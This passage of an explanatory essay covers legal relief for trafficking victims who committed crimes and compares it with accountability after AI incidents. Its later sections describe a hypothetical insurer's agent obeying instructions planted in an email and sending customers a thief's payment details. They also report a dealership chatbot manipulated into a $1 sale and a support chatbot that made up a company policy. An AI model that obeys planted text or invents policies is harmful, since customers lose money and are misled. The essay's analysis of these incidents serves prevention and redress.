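Someone forced to abuse a child on camera has a much less certain claim to relief. The federal offence of producing sexual images of a child covers anyone who uses or persuades a child to take part, and does not require force. Under the Act's wording, a conviction for it may count as non-violent even though the victim was a child. If prosecutors had instead charged sexual abuse by force, the same person could get no relief. No court appears to have ruled on this. If judges follow the wording, relief will depend on which charge a prosecutor chose, perhaps years before Congress passed the Act.

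The same problem affects victims who recruited others. In *The Non-Punishment Principle and Restorative Justice*, Wechsler (2026) assumed that a victim who used force to traffic a minor would have no defence under the bill. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that sex trafficking by force, fraud or coercion is not a crime of violence, since it can be committed by fraud alone. The Act lets judges hear police testimony about an applicant's role in coercing other victims into crime, so Congress seems to have expected recruiters to apply.

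### Criticism of the Act, and its first year

Survivors drafted the bill to cover a broad range of charges, but Congress narrowed the bill before passing it. Freedom Network USA's *FNUSA Recognizes Passage of Law Providing Limited Criminal Record Relief* welcomes the Act but calls for its quick expansion. The network, a coalition of anti-trafficking groups, had campaigned for such a law for more than ten years.

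Its objection to the violent crime rule is convincing because a trafficker can order a victim to commit robbery as easily as to file a false tax return. The criticism of section 45's excluded offences is convincing for the same reason.

The Act also leaves "direct result" undefined. ASISTA's *Trafficking Survivors' Relief Act of 2026*, a guide for lawyers, notes that it is unclear whether applicants must prove that someone coerced them into the crime itself. If courts require that, they will go back to asking whether the applicant was compelled to commit the crime, instead of whether the crime resulted from the trafficking. Boyd (2026), in *New Federal Post-Conviction Relief for Survivors of Human Trafficking*, advises lawyers to argue for the widest reading, which includes crimes that survivors commit to support themselves after they escape. That reading may be too wide for a theft two years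 after the escape, but it is reasonable for someone who stole food in her first week of freedom.

A court that vacates a conviction does not have to refund the fine. Freedom Network USA thinks this may conflict with a 2017 Supreme Court decision that states must return such payments when a conviction is overturned. Unless judges choose to refund the money, the government could keep fines that a trafficker paid from his victim's earnings, as the Swiss canton did.

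Survivors who are not citizens also can't be sure that immigration authorities will recognize a vacated conviction, because immigration law defines "conviction" in its own way. The authorities have generally disregarded a vacated conviction only if the court set it aside because of a legal defect rather than out of sympathy. Boyd argues that orders under the Act should qualify. One federal appeals court has since departed from the older approach in the case of a Mexican woman with a vacated state drug conviction, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Vacated Drug Conviction Can't Bar Admissibility*. Survivors should copy their files before a court expunges them, since they may later have to prove to an immigration officer what the files contained.

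In June 2026 Boyd knew of no successful application. Freedom Network USA's *FAQs about Federal Criminal Record Relief for Human Trafficking Survivors* (2026), updated in August, still described much about the process as unknown. No decision had become public by early December, but courts may have granted some applications without this becoming known, because the Act requires them to seal the files. Federal prosecutors must report the number and outcome of applications to the Attorney General by January 2027. The National Law Review's *Trafficking Survivors Relief Act Signed into Law* (2026) reports that one survivor who had testified to Congress announced a presidential pardon just after the signing. However, a pardon depends on one person's decision and does not turn a conviction into an acquittal.

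### The wider American map

Wechsler surveyed all fifty states and the District of Columbia and found that all but the District, Florida, Hawaii and Ohio have a law giving at least some trafficking victims immunity or a defence. Most of these laws require a causal link to the trafficking rather than proof of compulsion.

Twenty-one states limit the defence for adult trafficking victims to prostitution and related offences, and only fourteen allow a defence or immunity against a charge of trafficking others. Victims of any age can raise a defence to any crime in only four states: Oklahoma, South Carolina, Wisconsin and Wyoming.

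At least fourteen jurisdictions have special courts that can divert trafficking victims to treatment or social services instead of prison. The courts mostly handle minor prostitution charges, and critics object that a woman has to be arrested to get help. Some judges in these courts have jailed defendants, in one case to keep a woman away from an abusive former boyfriend while she waited for a place in a drug programme.

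A court can defeat even a broad law by reading it narrowly. An Ohio statute lets juvenile courts divert a child whose offence is "related to" her trafficking. A fifteen-year-old helped three adults rob the man who was trafficking her, and one or more of them shot him dead. In 2018 Ohio's Supreme Court held that her offences were not related to her trafficking, partly because there was no evidence that she was coerced into them or planned them to get free. It upheld her sentence of 21 years to life. The dissenting judges pointed out that the robbery targeted her trafficker. They had the better reading of "related to", which does not mean "caused by", though the killing was a strong reason to examine her intent closely.

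### What non-punishment leaves for the other victims

At a United Nations meeting in 2022, the United States and other governments defended punishing some trafficked offenders, arguing that the people those offenders had harmed also deserve accountability and justice. This objection is serious, because a pensioner who lost her savings is no better off for learning that the man who wrote to her was a prisoner.

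Wechsler proposes restorative justice, a process in which a trained facilitator brings together the person who caused harm, the person who suffered it and people who support them. They discuss what happened and agree on what might repair the harm. Wechsler draws on the practitioner Danielle Sered, who argues that offenders in prison do not have to hear how they harmed anyone, answer questions or make amends.

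One of Wechsler's examples is a Texas woman whose trafficker beat her and made her help rob a friend who had sheltered her. The woman also booked motel rooms for a sixteen-year-old girl he was trafficking. Prosecutors offered her a much shorter sentence if she testified against him, but she froze when she saw him in court. She is serving 23 years. A restorative process could have let the friend and the girl hear why the woman obeyed him and ask her questions.

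Wechsler would offer this process whenever there are reasonable grounds to think the offender is a trafficking victim. Wechsler sees a danger that the victim will accept blame that belongs to the trafficker, so the facilitator should understand how traffickers control people. Some scholars consider the process a punishment because it can be painful and burdensome. Wechsler answers that it does not aim to cause suffering. That answer is weaker if a defendant agrees to take part only to avoid trial. A woman with a complete defence should be able to refuse a meeting without risking a conviction.

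The proposal works best when the people involved know each other. It is less useful to someone cheated by a stranger in a scam compound. She may be one of hundreds of victims, and she mainly wants her money back. The worker who cheated her has no money to repay her, but his controllers may. In October 2025 American prosecutors moved to confiscate bitcoin then worth about 15 billion dollars from the alleged head of a group that ran compounds in Cambodia. Confiscated money could repay fraud victims, but the captive workers also have a claim to it, for their unpaid labour and for what the guards did to them.

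### Correcting the record after an AI incident

An AI agent does not need its name cleared, as a wrongly convicted trafficking victim does. But when a company reports that "the AI made a mistake", its account may be as wrong as the victim's conviction, because it can leave out the person who manipulated the agent just as the conviction leaves out the trafficker.

In case B, the insurer should record that an outsider planted the instructions, that the agent had permission to write to every customer, and which check was missing or failed. It also has to correct the accounts of the sixty customers who paid a thief, because its system shows their premiums as unpaid and may cancel their policies automatically. A customer who has a fire while her policy is cancelled could lose far more than 2,000 euros.

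The insurer can reverse some of the damage if it acts quickly. It can restore the policies, stop any unsent messages, and ask the banks to freeze the receiving account before the thief empties it. It must also warn all 4,000 customers, because the 3,940 who have not paid may still do so. A letter or a notice in the insurer's app would be safer than another email from the address that sent the false details.

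The insurer may also have to report the incident. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires insurers to report major computer incidents to their regulator and promptly tell customers whose financial interests are affected. Whether case B counts as major depends on thresholds such as the number of customers affected. If the outsider also obtained the customer list, the insurer would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

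A trafficking survivor benefits when a court removes her case from the records, but the record of an AI incident should be kept because other companies using the same model need to know how the attack worked. The insurer can remove customers' names before it shares the details.

### Why blaming "the AI" can leave the weakness in place

Suppose the insurer announces that its agent was faulty and replaces it. If the new agent reads the same public inbox, has the same customer list and can send payment details without approval, a slightly altered email may work again and do just as much harm.

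*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes several incidents in which fixing the problem mattered more than assigning blame. In one, in 2023, users manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. The chatbot had hardly any settings specific to selling cars. The dealership quickly switched it off, and new safeguards followed.

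In 2025, customers of Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, asked its support chatbot why they kept being logged out. The chatbot replied that they could use only one device per subscription, a policy it had made up. Cursor's chief executive apologised, refunded customers and promised to label AI replies. But correcting the chatbot's answer would not have stopped the logouts, which were caused by an unrelated bug.

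Before the insurer uses the agent in case B again, engineers should remove the planted text and test the agent with the original email and many variations of it. If the agent still follows planted text and the insurer cannot limit the damage, for instance by having someone approve payment messages, the insurer should withdraw the agent from that job.

### Four routes to compensation

The person harmed can sue the controller, who owes full compensation, but it is hard to find him while he still has the money to pay. Getting compensation is easier in trafficking cases because the trafficked person can often identify the controller, and American federal courts must order convicted traffickers to compensate their victims.

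The deployer is easier to find and usually has money, but the customer needs a legal ground to sue, such as carelessness or a broken contract. Haykel calls liability the "stick" because it also deters companies from causing harm. For a loss of 2,000 euros, though, a lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth. A lawsuit over carelessness may also fail because, as Haykel points out, some agents cause harm even when nobody was grossly careless.

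Liability insurance helps ensure that a company can pay customers' claims, though it does not give them new ones. It can also encourage precautions. Using the earlier figures, a 5 percent yearly chance of a 120,000-euro loss costs an insurer 6,000 euros a year on average. An approval step that cuts the chance to 1 percent lowers this to 1,200 euros, so the insurer could offer a discount larger than the 2,000 euros the step costs. Such cover may be hard to get, because since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI harm from general business policies.

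A no-fault fund, Haykel's "net", pays people quickly without deciding who was to blame. Britain has something close to this for payment fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, even if neither was careless.

Under the British rules, customers in case B would probably get their money back within days. The main weakness is that the banks would pay, while the companies that built and ran the agent might pay nothing. A fund for AI harms should therefore charge companies more if their agents cause more losses, and be able to recover money from any company that was careless.

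Haykel also describes a "carrot" that offers companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept measures such as outside audits. This might prevent some incidents. But if an audited insurer's AI agent still misled customers, the customers could sue only the thief, so a government that grants immunity should also create a fund to compensate people who are harmed.

### What each person receives

In case A, suppose a court fined the woman 1,000 euros for streaming before anyone looked into her debt. Viewers had paid 40,000 euros, of which the site kept 8,000. The man gave her 4,000 and kept 28,000. She should be acquitted, her record cleared and her fine refunded. The debt should be void, and the man should pay her the 28,000 euros plus compensation for what he did to her. She can claim the site's 8,000 only if the law where she sues makes companies liable for such profits and the site did more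 than host her account.

She will probably also want the recordings taken down. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request if the images were published without consent, and consent obtained by coercion does not count.

If her friend moved into the house, the friend has the same claims against the man. If the friend turned the offer down, she has lost no money, but the police should tell her who was behind the offer. The two women could meet with a facilitator if both want to. The friend may want to ask why she was chosen, and only the woman who wrote to her can answer that.

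In case B, assume the insurer was careless and a court reduces compensation by 30 percent for the ten customers who ignored their bank's warning.

| Person affected | What they receive |
|---|---|
| 50 customers who paid without a warning | €2,000 each |
| 10 customers who paid despite a warning | €1,400 each, and a claim against the outsider for the other €600 |
| 3,940 customers who did not pay | A warning and the correct payment details |
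| Holder of the receiving account | An assessment, if there are signs that someone forced her to open it |

The insurer pays the sixty customers and also restores their policies without a gap.

If the customers have no claim against either company, their compensation depends on whether a fund exists. A fund that covered 90 percent of each loss would pay every customer 1,800 euros, or 108,000 in total. If the police later recovered 30,000 euros, the first 12,000 should go to the customers to cover the rest of their losses, and the remaining 18,000 to the fund.
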